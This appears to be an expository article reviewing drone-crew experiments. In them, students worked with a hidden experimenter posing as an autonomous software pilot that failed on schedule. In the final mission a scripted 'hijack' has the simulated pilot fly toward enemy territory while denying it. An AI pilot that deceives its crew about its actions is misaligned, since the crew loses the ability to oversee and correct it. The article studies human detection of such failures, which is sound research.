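# Simulated autonomous pilots in drone crews: experiments on automation failure, autonomy failure and cyberattack

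## The crew, the task and the experiments

A remotely piloted aircraft system (RPAS) is an uncrewed aircraft together with the ground station and the people or software agents who operate it. In a series of experiments led from Arizona State University, crews of three flew a simulated RPAS on reconnaissance missions. In the main experiment, two students served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was a trained experimenter typing in another room, whom the students believed to be an autonomous software agent.

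Near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew the aircraft towards enemy territory and denied doing so. The navigator's map showed the aircraft heading for a waypoint that the experimenters had said in training to avoid. A student who noticed that the pilot's messages contradicted the map, and believed the map, was supposed to write to "intelligence", a chat contact played by another experimenter, and the mission would then end. No earlier failure had required this step. The pilot had misunderstood messages and left targets too soon, and displays had lost their information, but the crew could fix all of these problems by sending the right message to the pilot or to each other.

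The experiment tested more than how people cope with broken equipment, because one of the three crew members, the simulated pilot, could go wrong. The two students had no flight controls, so they could only talk to the pilot or report it.

### The ground station and the three roles

The simulator is at the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute in Mesa, Arizona. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, their final report to the Office of Naval Research (which funds research for the US Navy), trace the laboratory back to 1997 and count ten major studies of drone crews there by the time of writing. The simulator's designers modelled it on the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator, a reconnaissance drone, and aimed to reproduce the teamwork of that job more than the feel of flying. The simulator has eight consoles. Crew members use four, and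 experimenters use the other four to watch the mission, set off failures and record what the crew does.

Each role holds a part of what the crew needs, as Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe it. The navigator knows where the waypoints are and which limits on speed and altitude apply at each, and plans the route. The pilot controls altitude and airspeed and looks after fuel, landing gear and flaps. The photographer sets the camera and has a folder of good and bad example photographs to judge the result by. (Many of the papers use military abbreviations for the three: DEMPC for the navigator, AVO for the pilot and PLO for the photographer.)

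The crew tries to take good photographs of as many targets as possible. The targets lie inside restricted zones, which the aircraft has to enter and leave through set waypoints. An ordinary mission has 11 or 12 targets and lasts at most 40 minutes, so to photograph them all, a crew has between three and four minutes per target, including flying time.

Getting one photograph takes three exchanges in a fixed order, which the researchers call Information-Negotiation-Feedback. The instruction sheets that Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, reprints contain sample messages from which one can follow a target through:

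1. The navigator tells the pilot that the next waypoint is H-area, that it is a target, that the speed there must stay between 50 and 200 knots, that no altitude limit applies, and that the effective radius is five miles (the distance within which the aircraft counts as being at the target).
2. The photographer, whose camera settings demand a certain height, asks the pilot to go above 3,000 feet for H-area, and the two settle on a speed and altitude.
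3. The photographer takes the picture, checks it and reports that the crew has it and can move on.

The pilot needs the first message to know the limits within which to negotiate, and the last to know that the work at the target is done. The messages are simple, but timing them is difficult because the aircraft keeps flying while people type.

The crews communicated by text chat. The laboratory had previously used voice, and switched partly because a software pilot could handle text better than speech and partly because military command posts were moving to chat. Cooke and colleagues compared the two in 20 all-human crews. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message. The voice crews scored somewhat higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the crews, shorter delays were associated with better performance.

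The instruction sheets asked students to write their chat messages to this pilot in plain full sentences, to avoid abbreviations such as "A>3000", and to put everything about a waypoint into one message. The last rule was meant to keep the pilot from attaching a request to the wrong waypoint. This could happen if the navigator announced the next waypoint in one message and its limits in a second, and the photographer asked in between for more altitude at the present target. Lematta also points out that the pilot did not confirm that it had understood, so students could learn only from the aircraft's behaviour whether a message had got through.

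### Automation, autonomy and the human-autonomy team

The researchers call such a crew a human-autonomy team, meaning a team in which at least one person and one autonomous agent hold interdependent roles and work together over time on a shared task. The definition depends on what "autonomous" means, and the word's use for machines is much disputed. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, adopt what they call a practical convention. Automation carries out a task only when a person directs it to, while an autonomous machine is able and free to decide and act by itself. People supervise automation but work with autonomous machines as peers, each with their own expertise and authority to act.

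In the drone crew, Demir and colleagues treat the aircraft and its systems as the automation, and the synthetic pilot as the autonomy, a teammate that helps to control the automation. It is an automation failure when a screen in the ground station loses its altitude reading, and an autonomy failure when the pilot has the reading but acts on it for the wrong target.

The script gave the pilot limited autonomy. The experimenter used a restricted vocabulary and predetermined responses, and Lematta describes the imitated software as able to handle only routine coordination. The students' side of the relationship fits the definition better. They could inform the pilot, ask it for things and object to what it did, but they could not take over. That side probably matters more for a study of how people respond to a failing teammate.

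### The main experiment

Forty-four students took part, in 22 crews of two students and the hidden experimenter. The 21 men and 23 women were 18 to 36 years old, with an average age of 23. All had to be fluent in English, and each earned $10 an hour. In each crew, one student was randomly assigned to navigate and the other to take the photographs. The two sat in the same room, separated by a partition, and never met the pilot.

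The participants attended two sessions of about seven hours, one or two weeks apart. The first began with half an hour of instruction on slides and half an hour of supervised practice, during which the experimenters used a checklist to confirm that both students could do their jobs. The students then flew four missions, followed by six more in the second session. At 40 minutes each, the missions gave them up to six hours and 40 minutes of flying. They started as novices but had a good deal of practice in this one task by the end.

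Mission 1 was a baseline with no failures. In each of the other nine, the experimenters triggered one automation failure and one autonomy failure, each at a target chosen in advance, and the last mission also included the hijack. The mission continued whether or not the crew dealt with a failure. After every mission, the students saw their own and their crew's scores next to the averages of earlier crews. They also filled in questionnaires on workload and trust, and the researchers recorded their heart rate, brain activity, facial expressions and chat messages. The Office of Naval Research funded the experiment, as it had the earlier ones with a synthetic pilot.

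The experiment had no comparison group. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) lists it in an overview of the designs as having no conditions. All crews flew the same ten missions and met the same failures. No crew with an openly human pilot went through these failures, so the experiment does not show whether people would have rescued a human colleague more often or sooner. It also does not show how much the scores rise through practice alone, because no crew flew ten missions without failures.

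The fixed schedule also makes changes between early and late missions hard to interpret. They may come from learning, from the particular failures scheduled late, or from the missions themselves. The clearest example is the last mission, which Demir, McNeese and Cooke class as high-workload. In their simulator, that means 20 targets instead of the 11 to 13 in other missions, so crews faced the hijack when they were already at their busiest. The design does allow comparisons between kinds of failure within the same crews, and between stronger and weaker crews.

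The number of crews also varies between publications. McNeese and colleagues, Lematta, and Demir and colleagues all report 22 crews and 44 participants. Demir, McNeese and Cooke report 20 crews and 40 participants for what is clearly the same experiment, and do not explain the difference. Perhaps they left out two crews, as others did in some analyses. When McNeese and colleagues sorted the crews into low, medium and high performers, they excluded two that had scored well but overcome few failures. Lematta used the same grouping but attributes one exclusion to measurement error and the other to extremely low performance. With so few crews, leaving out two can change an average, so percentages from different papers on this experiment may not match exactly.

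### How the experimenters scored a crew

The researchers used three measures of success, and a crew could do well on one and badly on another.

The mission performance score covers the whole 40 minutes. A crew starts with 1,000 points and loses points for time spent in warning or alarm states, for missed targets and, most heavily, for a low rate of good photographs per minute. No crew came near the maximum. In Lematta's analysis of 19 crews, the high performers averaged 381 points, the middle group 303 and the low performers 275. The score is useful for ranking crews but means little by itself.

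Target processing efficiency is a score for a single target. It also starts at 1,000. The crew loses one point for each second the aircraft spends inside the target's radius and another 200 if the photograph is bad or missing. A crew that spends 90 seconds there scores 910 with a good photo and 710 without one. Lematta's three groups averaged 904, 898 and 829 points per target. The middle group nearly matched the best group on this measure, but its score for the whole mission was much closer to the weakest group's. Lematta interprets this to mean that the middle crews kept up at the targets, but that doing so hurt their performance on the rest of the mission.

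The third measure is the number of failures overcome. A crew overcomes a failure by completing the response the experimenters defined for it within a time limit. For an automation failure, the crew must exchange the missing information and take a good photo within 400 seconds. A crew could overcome at most 19 failures: two in each of nine missions, plus the hijack at the end.

The second and third measures can conflict. Suppose a crew's pilot has lost its altitude display, and the students work out what is missing, pass on the figures and get their photo after 350 seconds inside the radius. They have overcome the failure and score 650 for the target. A crew that gave up after 30 seconds and flew on would not overcome the failure, but would score 770. Target processing efficiency suits routine work, where speed is a fair sign of good coordination, but during a failure it can reward a crew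 for giving up. Crews with high scores and few failures overcome, like those that McNeese and colleagues set aside as paradoxical, are therefore less strange than they look.

The researchers sorted the crews into three groups after the experiment, using a clustering procedure based on all three measures, including the number of failures overcome. High-performing crews therefore overcame more failures than low-performing ones partly because of how the groups were defined. Differences in things not used for the clustering, such as trust or the way crews wrote to each other, are more informative.

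### Before and after the main experiment

The main experiment is the third of four in which crews flew with a real or pretended synthetic pilot. The first two date from a project that ran from 2011 to 2016. (Cooke and colleagues number them 2 and 3 in their report, because the comparison of voice and chat comes first.)

- **A human pilot under a false label.** In 20 crews an ordinary participant flew the aircraft, and the researchers told half of the navigators and photographers that this pilot was synthetic, to see what the belief alone would change.
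- **A working software pilot.** In 30 crews Cooke and colleagues compared a program built on a computer model of human cognition with a novice human pilot and with an experimenter who was expert at drawing information out of the others.
- **The main experiment.** The researchers put an experimenter in the software's place, so that they could make the pilot fail on schedule, and published the first results in 2018.
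- **The training experiment.** Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether crews cope better with failures after training in communication or in trust calibration, that is, in matching their trust in an agent to its actual reliability.

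## An experimenter in place of the autonomous pilot

The main experiment used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that participants believe is real. The method is named after the children's story in which a man behind a curtain poses as a great wizard.

Two other designs look similar. In a study with a working agent, a real program does the job, so participants' beliefs about it are true and its errors are real, but experimenters cannot easily choose when the errors happen. In a study with an openly human confederate, a trained experimenter follows a script and participants know they are dealing with a person. The experimenters control the errors, but they learn only how people treat other people.

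In the Wizard-of-Oz method, a hidden person follows a script to play the part of the machine. The method works only if the participants believe the machine is real and the hidden person behaves enough like one. The Arizona group had evidence on both points before the main experiment, because it had already tested how a false label affects a crew and had flown with a real software pilot.

### Keeping up the pretence

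The students communicated with the pilot only by text chat, so they could not see or hear that it was a person. The experimenter used a restricted vocabulary resembling that of the earlier software pilot, and Lematta describes the pilot's messages as coming from a rules-based script. A competent human pilot would have picked up on hints about how a teammate was doing and anticipated what the others would need, so the experimenter deliberately did neither.

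The students' instruction sheets also came from the earlier experiment. Cooke and colleagues had written them for the software pilot, which could not handle the range of ordinary English that people typed. The researchers preferred to avoid the language problem so they could study teamwork. One example was a warning against typing "haere" for H-area, because the program might confuse it with "here".

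In the main experiment, the pilot could read any English, but the researchers kept most of the sheets' text. The sheets now supported the pretence by opening with a reminder that one teammate was synthetic, and the experimenters told the students that the sheets would be especially useful for that reason. But some of the old wording worked against it. The sheets advised students not to assume that their teammates were native English speakers, and the navigator's sheet mentioned what the pilot needed for "his or her piloting task".

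The researchers also added sample messages to the new sheets for reporting the aircraft's distance, bearing, altitude and airspeed. Figures of this kind disappeared from a screen in an automation failure, so the students had the wording for the repair on paper before anything failed. The photographer's sheet also included the request to go back to a target, which is the remedy when the pilot leaves too soon. The experiment therefore measured how well crews recovered when they had suitable messages at hand, though they still had to notice the problem and work out which message to send. Crews without such sheets might have done worse.

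The debriefing came at the end of the second session, so any student who believed in the synthetic pilot still believed in it during the week or two between sessions.

### What the label alone changed

The belief experiment tested the false label without any acting, because ordinary participants flew the aircraft. The pilots in the ten crews with the label did not know about it and wrote as they liked, so any difference between the groups should have come from what the other two members believed.

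The label made almost no difference to the overall result. Crews with a supposedly synthetic pilot averaged 256 points per mission and the others 259, and the two groups sent about the same number of messages. But Cooke and colleagues did find differences in how the crews worked and how they felt about it:

- Members of the "synthetic" crews made 696 suggestions to each other, against 511 in the other crews. Nearly all came from the navigator and the photographer.
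- By the last mission they reported less workload.
- The navigators and photographers agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member, and were keener to fly with the same pilot again.

Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a need for control, and add that people may find it unnatural to hand control to a nonhuman teammate. The statistical evidence for the extra suggestions is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of suggestions across all missions, and the researchers rely on a pattern in particular missions, using a looser significance threshold than usual. The results on liking the pilot are statistically much stronger.

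In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke report from later analyses of the same crews that those who believed the pilot was synthetic planned less and processed targets less efficiently. The researchers conclude that the belief alone made it harder for people to plan and to anticipate what their teammates needed. This is plausible, since someone who thinks the pilot is a machine may give it instructions instead of discussing the next step with it. However, the original 2016 analysis found no significant difference in planning, so the planning result depends on how the researchers analysed the messages.

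It is also unclear whether the comparison crews had met their pilot. According to the 2016 report, the experimenters told them that the pilot was a person at another location. According to the 2019 summary, all three crew members signed their consent forms together and saw each other. If the 2019 summary is right, the groups differed in more than their beliefs about the pilot, because only the comparison crews had met theirs. That could easily affect how much they planned with the pilot.

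The experiment also cannot show how the label affects a crew's response to failure. The experimenters staged disruptions, many of them breakdowns in communication, but the crews mostly did not notice them. People are used to waiting for a reply in a text chat.

### Flying with real software

The next experiment used a working pilot built on ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a computer model of how people remember, learn skills and act. Programmers specify the model's task largely as if-then rules. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One part of the program interpreted messages, another composed them and managed the dialogue, a third flew the aircraft, and a fourth kept track of the situation for the other three.

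In testing, the program averaged 889 points over 120 runs with simple software agents as its crewmates, while novice human pilots averaged about 765. The score covers the pilot's own work, starting at 1,000 and falling with alarms, warnings and departures from the route. Cooke and colleagues then compared the program with novice and trained human pilots over five missions, with ten crews for each kind of pilot.

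| Average | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

With human crewmates, the program's own score was almost 300 points lower than in testing. Over whole missions, the difference in the table between its crews and the novices' crews is not statistically significant, but its crews were less efficient at the targets. They also got worse between the first mission and the last, while the experimenter's crews improved.

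The crews also had to deal with "roadblocks", the researchers' term for unexpected events such as new targets. The software's crews overcame somewhat fewer roadblocks than the novices' crews, but the difference was not significant, and with ten crews in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experimenter's crews had odds of overcoming a roadblock about four times those of the novices' crews and seven times those of the software's crews.

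The software pilot's main weakness was that it did not anticipate what its crewmates needed. In the conference talk *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cooke (2019) shows part of a chat log between the pilot and its human crewmates. The pilot asks for the effective radius of one waypoint, which the navigator sends after 32 seconds, and then for the name of the next, which the navigator sends after 56 seconds. When the pilot next asks where to go, it waits more than two minutes for an answer, and in the meantime the navigator sends a speed limit for the previous waypoint. The coordination works, but each question takes time while the aircraft keeps flying.

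The human members' behaviour differed too. Crews with the software pilot exchanged fewer status updates than the experimenter's crews, and repeated requests more often than either other group. All-human crews asked about each other's status less as they gained experience, presumably because they learned to volunteer the information. In the software pilot's crews, the frequency of these questions did not change. Demir, McNeese and Cooke call this influence of one member on the others' communication "entrainment", and consider it one of the most important findings of the series.

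The program also broke down in four missions and stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they sent well-structured messages in good time. The researchers had to replace the missing scores with statistical estimates.

### Why the researchers used a stand-in

The practical reason for using an experimenter, according to McNeese and colleagues, was that nobody had to program an agent. The software pilot's history shows how much work this could save. The researchers first tried to connect the program in Ohio to the simulator in Arizona, but firewalls interfered, so they moved the program's hardware and software to Arizona. They rewrote the simulator's software because the old version did not run properly on the new equipment. They then held repeated trials with colleagues as participants, and still needed the instruction sheets to keep people's English within the program's limits.

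But the researchers already had a pilot that could fly missions by the time of the main experiment, so saving effort cannot be the whole explanation. In her talk, Cooke says that the experimenter "failed in specific ways at specific times", which the existing program was not built to do. She also argues more generally that the method lets questions about teamwork guide the development of autonomous systems, since researchers can find out what people need from a machine teammate before anyone builds it.

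Other reasons can be inferred from the earlier results. The software could handle only routine coordination, and the main experiment was about departures from routine. Programmers could perhaps have made it misread a message at a chosen target, but they would also have had to keep it from failing at other times. Otherwise, a crew might have faced a planned failure and a real one together, making its result hard to compare with those of other crews. A trained person could make the same mistakes at the same targets for all 22 crews and otherwise fly competently. A person could also play the hijacked pilot, which had to give false answers to questions about its course.

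### Whether the students believed it

The best evidence on whether participants believe the pilot is synthetic comes from the earlier experiment with the false label, and it is discouraging. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was a human participant. Of the 20 navigators and photographers who were told their pilot was synthetic, 18 (90%) said yes.

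Cooke and colleagues reply that the question was leading, because it may have prompted people to guess the truth at that moment. They therefore cannot tell how many had suspected it during the missions. They add that the label must have meant something to the participants, because it had effects. Both points are fair, but neither shows that people believed the label. Someone told that a colleague is a computer program may write differently just in case, or because the experimenter seems to expect it.

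The pretence was probably more convincing in the main experiment, where a trained person kept to a limited vocabulary, than in the belief experiment, where the pilots wrote freely. But the students had up to ten missions in which to become suspicious, twice as many as in the earlier experiment. Neither McNeese and colleagues nor Lematta reports a suspicion check, so it is unknown how many of the 44 students saw through the pretence.

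After each session, McNeese and colleagues had the students rate the statement that chatting with the synthetic pilot felt like talking to a real person. In the high-performing crews, the average fell from 2.76 to 2.34 on a five-point scale, and the researchers conclude that these students increasingly saw the pilot as a machine. That conclusion requires 1 to mean "strongly disagree", as it does in the paper's results section, but in the methods section 1 means "strongly agree". The version in the results section is probably right, because it also fits the researchers' interpretation of the other ratings, whereas the reversed scale would mean that the students trusted the machine more than each other.

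Even then, the rating is weak evidence of belief. A conversation with a person who repeats stock phrases can feel mechanical even to someone who knows it is a person. The reported change also covers only the high-performing crews, of which there were about six. The laboratory did collect data that could show more about what the students believed. The observers who coded the chat messages could mark when a student called the pilot "him" or "her" or wrote "please", and when a student called it "it" or gave it bare commands. Lematta reprints this coding guide but does not analyse the results. Comparing these messages with answers to a neutral question about the pilot would have been a better test than the leading question.

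The doubt matters more for some findings than for others. A student who wants a confused pilot to fly to the right target has to repeat the message whether the pilot is a program or a person. The number of failures that crews overcame should therefore depend less on whether students believed the pilot was a program, though people may be more patient with one kind of pilot than the other. The doubt matters more for ratings of trust in "the synthetic agent", because a student who suspected that the pilot was human may have been rating the experimenter.

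### Whether a person can fail like software

The pilot's scripted errors resembled real weaknesses of the software but were much tidier than its actual failures. A crew could correct the scripted errors by sending the right message persistently enough, whereas no message helped when the software stopped responding. The main experiment therefore shows how crews deal with a pilot that makes correctable mistakes, but provides little evidence of how they deal with one that breaks down altogether.

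The experimenter also imitated a particular generation of software. A pilot built on a current language model could read abbreviations and misspellings, and would write fluently. It would probably make fewer mistakes about wording, but those it did make might be harder to recognise because its messages would sound sensible. Crews would then need different clues from those the students in Arizona had.

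The experimenter may also have played the pilot inconsistently. With 22 crews flying ten missions each, someone had to act as a limited computer program for as much as 147 hours. Over that time, a person may get quicker, get bored or begin to help a struggling crew without meaning to. In the ACT-R comparison, the trained experimenter raised the crews' scores far above the novices', largely by asking the right questions at the right moment. The pilot in the main experiment was supposed to avoid such help. If the experimenter gave it in some missions and not others, that might account for part of the difference between crews.

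The autonomy failures depended most on the experimenter playing the pilot. The pilot had to misunderstand a message until the students corrected the misunderstanding properly. Unless the script covered every case, the experimenter had to judge when a correction was good enough, and that judgement affected whether a crew passed. In the automation failures, the failed displays required no acting, although the pilot still took part in the conversation that followed.

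The restricted vocabulary and the script must have limited this drift. The chat system stored the messages and their times, so the researchers could have checked whether the pilot answered early and late crews equally fast and in the same words. Neither McNeese and colleagues nor Lematta reports such a check. They describe the experimenter as well trained, but do not say how many people played the pilot, what the training involved or how often the pilot departed from the script.

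Laurel Riek, whom Demir, McNeese and Cooke cite for the method, published reporting guidelines for Wizard-of-Oz studies in 2012. Better reporting would help readers judge how far to trust the comparisons between crews, although it cannot make the experimenter's performance more consistent.

The method also requires deceiving the students, who gave written consent without knowing who their pilot was. An ethics board at the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute approved the work, and the students were debriefed after the last mission. The risk to them seems small, since the aircraft was imaginary and the false belief concerned a colleague they would never meet. The deception may do more harm to the research, because all the crews came from one university community and a debriefed student could reveal it to a friend who had not yet taken part.

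### A working pilot that failed without warning

A working agent avoids the deception, but its failures are harder to study. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested one with 28 participants at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each participant acted as an analyst in a flight simulator, searching a coastline for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. The participants were not pilots, but unlike the students in Arizona, they could override the program by choosing another waypoint.

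The researchers compared two versions of the pilot, each with few and with many ships to watch. One version followed a fixed search pattern and left the participant to avoid enemy weapons. The other avoided them by itself, changing its steering commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft out of range of every enemy ship.

This usually worked, and it greatly reduced the damage to the aircraft when there were many ships. But sometimes the danger zones overlapped or closed in and left no safe command. The program then flew on into enemy range without warning, and the aircraft was damaged if the participant did not notice and reroute it. Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this as an example of overreliance on automation.

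With many ships on the map, 70% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the simpler pilot, but only 44% did so after flying with the one that avoided danger. Participants may have paid less attention when the pilot protected them. However, the researchers asked about the number of enemy ships after the flight with the simpler pilot and about the emptiest part of the search area after the other flight, and the second question may have been harder.

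These failures were more realistic than staged ones because they arose unplanned from the program's own limits, in the busiest missions. Because they were unplanned, they are also hard to compare. Only some participants experienced one, the experimenters did not choose when it happened, and the resulting damage appears in the analysis as a few extreme scores. Participants who experienced a failure said in interviews that they trusted the pilot less afterwards, but Agbeyibor and colleagues, unlike the Arizona researchers, could not measure how recovery changed from one failure to the next.

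Their study also shows that using a real machine does not determine what people believe about it. Two participants, who said they knew little about AI, thought the pilot was pursuing its own goals or manoeuvring to suggest something to them, though the program could do neither. They had expected a highly intelligent partner and interpreted its flying accordingly.

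## Automation failures and autonomy failures

The pilot program in Georgia failed when the enemy ships happened to leave it no safe course. In Arizona, the experimenters scheduled the simulated pilot's failures and decided in advance what would fix each one. Apart from the hijack, they planned six failures, three in the displays and three in the pilot's behaviour.

In an automation failure, one crew member can no longer read figures that another can still see, and the crew fixes this by passing the figures on. In an autonomy failure, the simulated pilot behaves incorrectly, and the students have to correct it by repeating a message until it acts as it should or by ordering it back to the target.

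Crews had limited time to deal with either kind of failure. McNeese and colleagues state the 400-second limit for automation failures but give no figure for the pilot's errors. Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024) don't give one either, although their paper, *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, describes each failure and its remedy in the most detail. They report that the crew had to end up with a good photograph with either kind of failure.

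### The three display failures

Each crew member has a screen that shows the aircraft's status. When the photographer's screen fails, the photographer can no longer see the current and next waypoints, or the time, distance, bearing and deviation from the course. Nobody else can see that the screen is blank, so the photographer has to report the failure and get the missing information from the pilot.

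The other two display failures affect the pilot. In the milder one, the pilot loses only the current airspeed and altitude. The photographer's screen still shows both, so the photographer can supply them, and presumably so can the navigator, whose status screen also shows them. In the more severe one, the pilot also loses the remaining time, distance and bearing to the target, and needs figures from both students.

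The students could not see the pilot's screen, so they could learn of these two failures only through the chat, presumably when the pilot asked for figures it normally read itself.

In an invented example of the repair, the aircraft is approaching a target called H-area, and the photographer needs an altitude above 3,000 feet. The pilot's airspeed and altitude readings disappear, so the pilot writes to the photographer, "What are the current altitude and airspeed?" The photographer reads the status screen and answers, "The current altitude is 2500. The current airspeed is 180." The photographer then asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet for H-area.

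The pilot can start to climb but cannot see when to stop. A photographer who understands the problem therefore keeps reporting, "The current altitude is 2900," and then, "The current altitude is 3100. Stay there." The photographer then takes the picture and tells the pilot to move on. A photographer who treats the pilot's question as an ordinary request may answer once and wait, while the pilot flies without an altitude reading and the 400 seconds run down.

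### The three pilot errors

Lematta calls two of the errors full and partial comprehension failures. Harrison and colleagues label them differently, but readers can match the two sets of labels by the missions in which the errors occurred.

In a full misunderstanding, the pilot keeps asking a student for information the student has already sent. The student can see the repeated requests in the chat. The remedy is to resend the information about the next target, and to keep trying if the first attempt fails.

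In a partial misunderstanding, the pilot acts on a message but gets part of it wrong. For example, it may keep adjusting the altitude for the wrong target. The main symptom is the aircraft's behaviour. Both students can see the altitude, but the photographer is better placed to notice that it is wrong because the photographer knows what the camera needs. The photographer can repair the error by repeating the altitude for the current target, or the navigator can do so by sending the information for the next one.

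In the third error, the pilot leaves before the photographer has taken the picture. The photographer can notice this directly. The navigator sees the aircraft move away on the map, but has to realise that no message about a finished photograph has arrived. Either of them can send the pilot back.

In another invented example, the crew is at H-area and will fly to F-area next. The photographer writes, "Raise altitude above 3000 feet for H-area." The pilot applies the request to F-area and stays at 2,000 feet. This pilot never confirms that it has understood a message, so the photographer cannot tell from its silence whether it has. After half a minute, the photographer checks the altitude, finds it unchanged and resends the message. The navigator, who has seen the exchange, sends the full details for F-area so that the pilot has the right limits for each target. The aircraft climbs, and the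 photographer takes the picture.

In the example with the blank display, the pilot detected that information was missing and asked for it. Here, nothing prompted the pilot to ask, so the repair could begin only after a student had compared the aircraft's altitude with the one requested. Even when working normally, the pilot often asked questions and never acknowledged answers, so a student could easily mistake the beginning of an error for routine slowness.

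### The schedule

Every crew met the failures in the same order and at the same targets, as Lematta's timetable shows:

| Mission | Display failure | Pilot error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Photographer's status, 2nd target | Full misunderstanding, 4th target |
| 3 | Pilot's status, 4th target | Leaving early, 2nd target |
| 4 | Pilot's airspeed and altitude, 1st target | Partial misunderstanding, 3rd target |
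| 5 | Pilot's airspeed and altitude, 2nd target | Leaving early, 4th target |
| 6 | Photographer's status, 4th target | Full misunderstanding, 2nd target |
| 7 | Pilot's status, 1st target | Leaving early, 3rd target |
| 8 | Pilot's airspeed and altitude, 3rd target | Partial misunderstanding, 1st target |
| 9 | Photographer's status, 3rd target | Leaving early, 5th target |
| 10 | Pilot's airspeed and altitude, 2nd target | Partial misunderstanding, 4th target |

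Each crew therefore faced nine display failures and nine pilot errors. By the end of Mission 4, the last of the first session, it had seen all six types once. One ordinary target always separated the two failures in a mission. Both failures came within the first five targets, which left most of the mission undisturbed.

The six types were not equally common. The pilot left early four times and completely misunderstood a message twice. Among the display failures, the pilot's airspeed and altitude disappeared four times, the photographer's status three times and the pilot's full status twice. In six of the nine display failures, the missing information was the pilot's, and the students depended on the pilot to tell them.

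### How often crews overcame the failures

McNeese and colleagues report that crews overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures. If these are shares of all the failures staged for the 22 crews, the crews overcame about 129 of 198 automation failures and about 127 of 198 autonomy failures.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke report in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* that crews overcame more automation failures as the missions went on, but fewer autonomy failures. They do not give the success rate for each mission, so the size of the change is unknown. But the average success rates for the two types of failure are almost equal, so the trends probably crossed, with crews handling the pilot's errors better than blank displays in the early missions and worse in the later ones.

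This makes it hard to say which kind was more difficult. Measured by the number of failures overcome, the two kinds were equally difficult over the experiment as a whole. Harrison and colleagues, however, call autonomy failures more challenging. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* also reports that crews in the same kind of task were more resilient during automation failures and made better progress towards their targets. These judgements may well be right about how fast or smoothly crews recovered.

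### Why the trends may have diverged

Practice can easily explain the improvement with display failures. Much the same figures were missing each time, they appeared in the same places on the other screens, and the instruction sheets gave the wording for reporting them. Once a crew had worked out who could read which figures, it could use the same solution again.

It is harder to explain why crews got worse at dealing with the pilot's errors. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* offers three possible reasons why crews coped less well with these errors than with display failures:

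- Automation failures were more explicit, because at least one crew member contacted the others about them.
- Crews took longer to identify autonomy failures, because the pilot's abnormal behaviour was less straightforward to recognise.
- The students trusted the pilot too much.

The first two explanations fit the way the failures worked, but they describe a constant difference. A partial misunderstanding was no less explicit in Mission 10 than in Mission 4, so explicitness alone cannot explain a decline. Too much trust could explain a decline if the students relied on the pilot more and more, but McNeese and colleagues found that the students' ratings of trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions.

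Fatigue fits the two trends better, and Harrison and colleagues mention the long sessions as a limitation. A tired student can still answer a pilot who asks for an altitude, but may be slower to notice an aircraft flying at the wrong one. If so, practice would have helped crews with failures they were alerted to, while fatigue hurt them most on failures they had to notice themselves. The experimenters could have tested this by checking whether success fell within the second session and whether it was higher on the first mission after the break.

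Students may also have decided that some errors were not worth correcting. Crews could score better by giving up on a difficult photograph, and as they learned this from their results, they may have let the pilot fly on more often.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke compare a high-performing and a low-performing crew in Mission 10. The stronger crew wrote more in the chat during every failure and overcame them all. The weaker crew communicated actively about the display failure and overcame it, but the navigator sent no messages during the pilot's error. According to the timetable, that error was a partial misunderstanding, which the photographer could have repaired alone by repeating the altitude. The navigator's silence was therefore not the crew's only problem, and it is unclear from this example whether the two students missed the error or ignored it.

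All of these explanations depend on a change in the crews. Because the order was fixed, the later pilot errors may instead have been harder. Full misunderstandings occurred only in Missions 2 and 6, whereas two of the three partial misunderstandings came in Missions 8 and 10. If students found it easier to recognise a repeated question than a wrong altitude, success would have fallen towards the end even if no crew had changed. Similarly, success with display failures could have risen because the pilot lost only its airspeed and altitude in two of the last three missions, probably the easiest gap to fill.

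The best check would use a single failure, the pilot's early departure, which recurred regularly in Missions 3, 5, 7 and 9. If crews corrected this error less and less often, the decline would be hard to attribute to the mixture of failures. If their success stayed the same or rose, the apparent decline would probably come from the schedule. McNeese and colleagues, Lematta, and Harrison and colleagues all had data on individual failures, but none reports success rates for each of the six types.

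If half of the crews had flown the failure missions in reverse order, the experiment could have separated the effect of experience from the effect of the type of failure. Early and late missions would then have contained the same mixture of failures across the whole experiment. The later training experiment suggests that crews could improve at handling the pilot's errors, because crews trained in coordination overcame more of them.

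### Sorting the crews into performance groups

Crews differed a great deal in how well they coped. McNeese and colleagues divided them into low, medium and high performers using k-means clustering, which groups similar cases. The procedure starts with a provisional centre for each group and assigns every crew to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its crews and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

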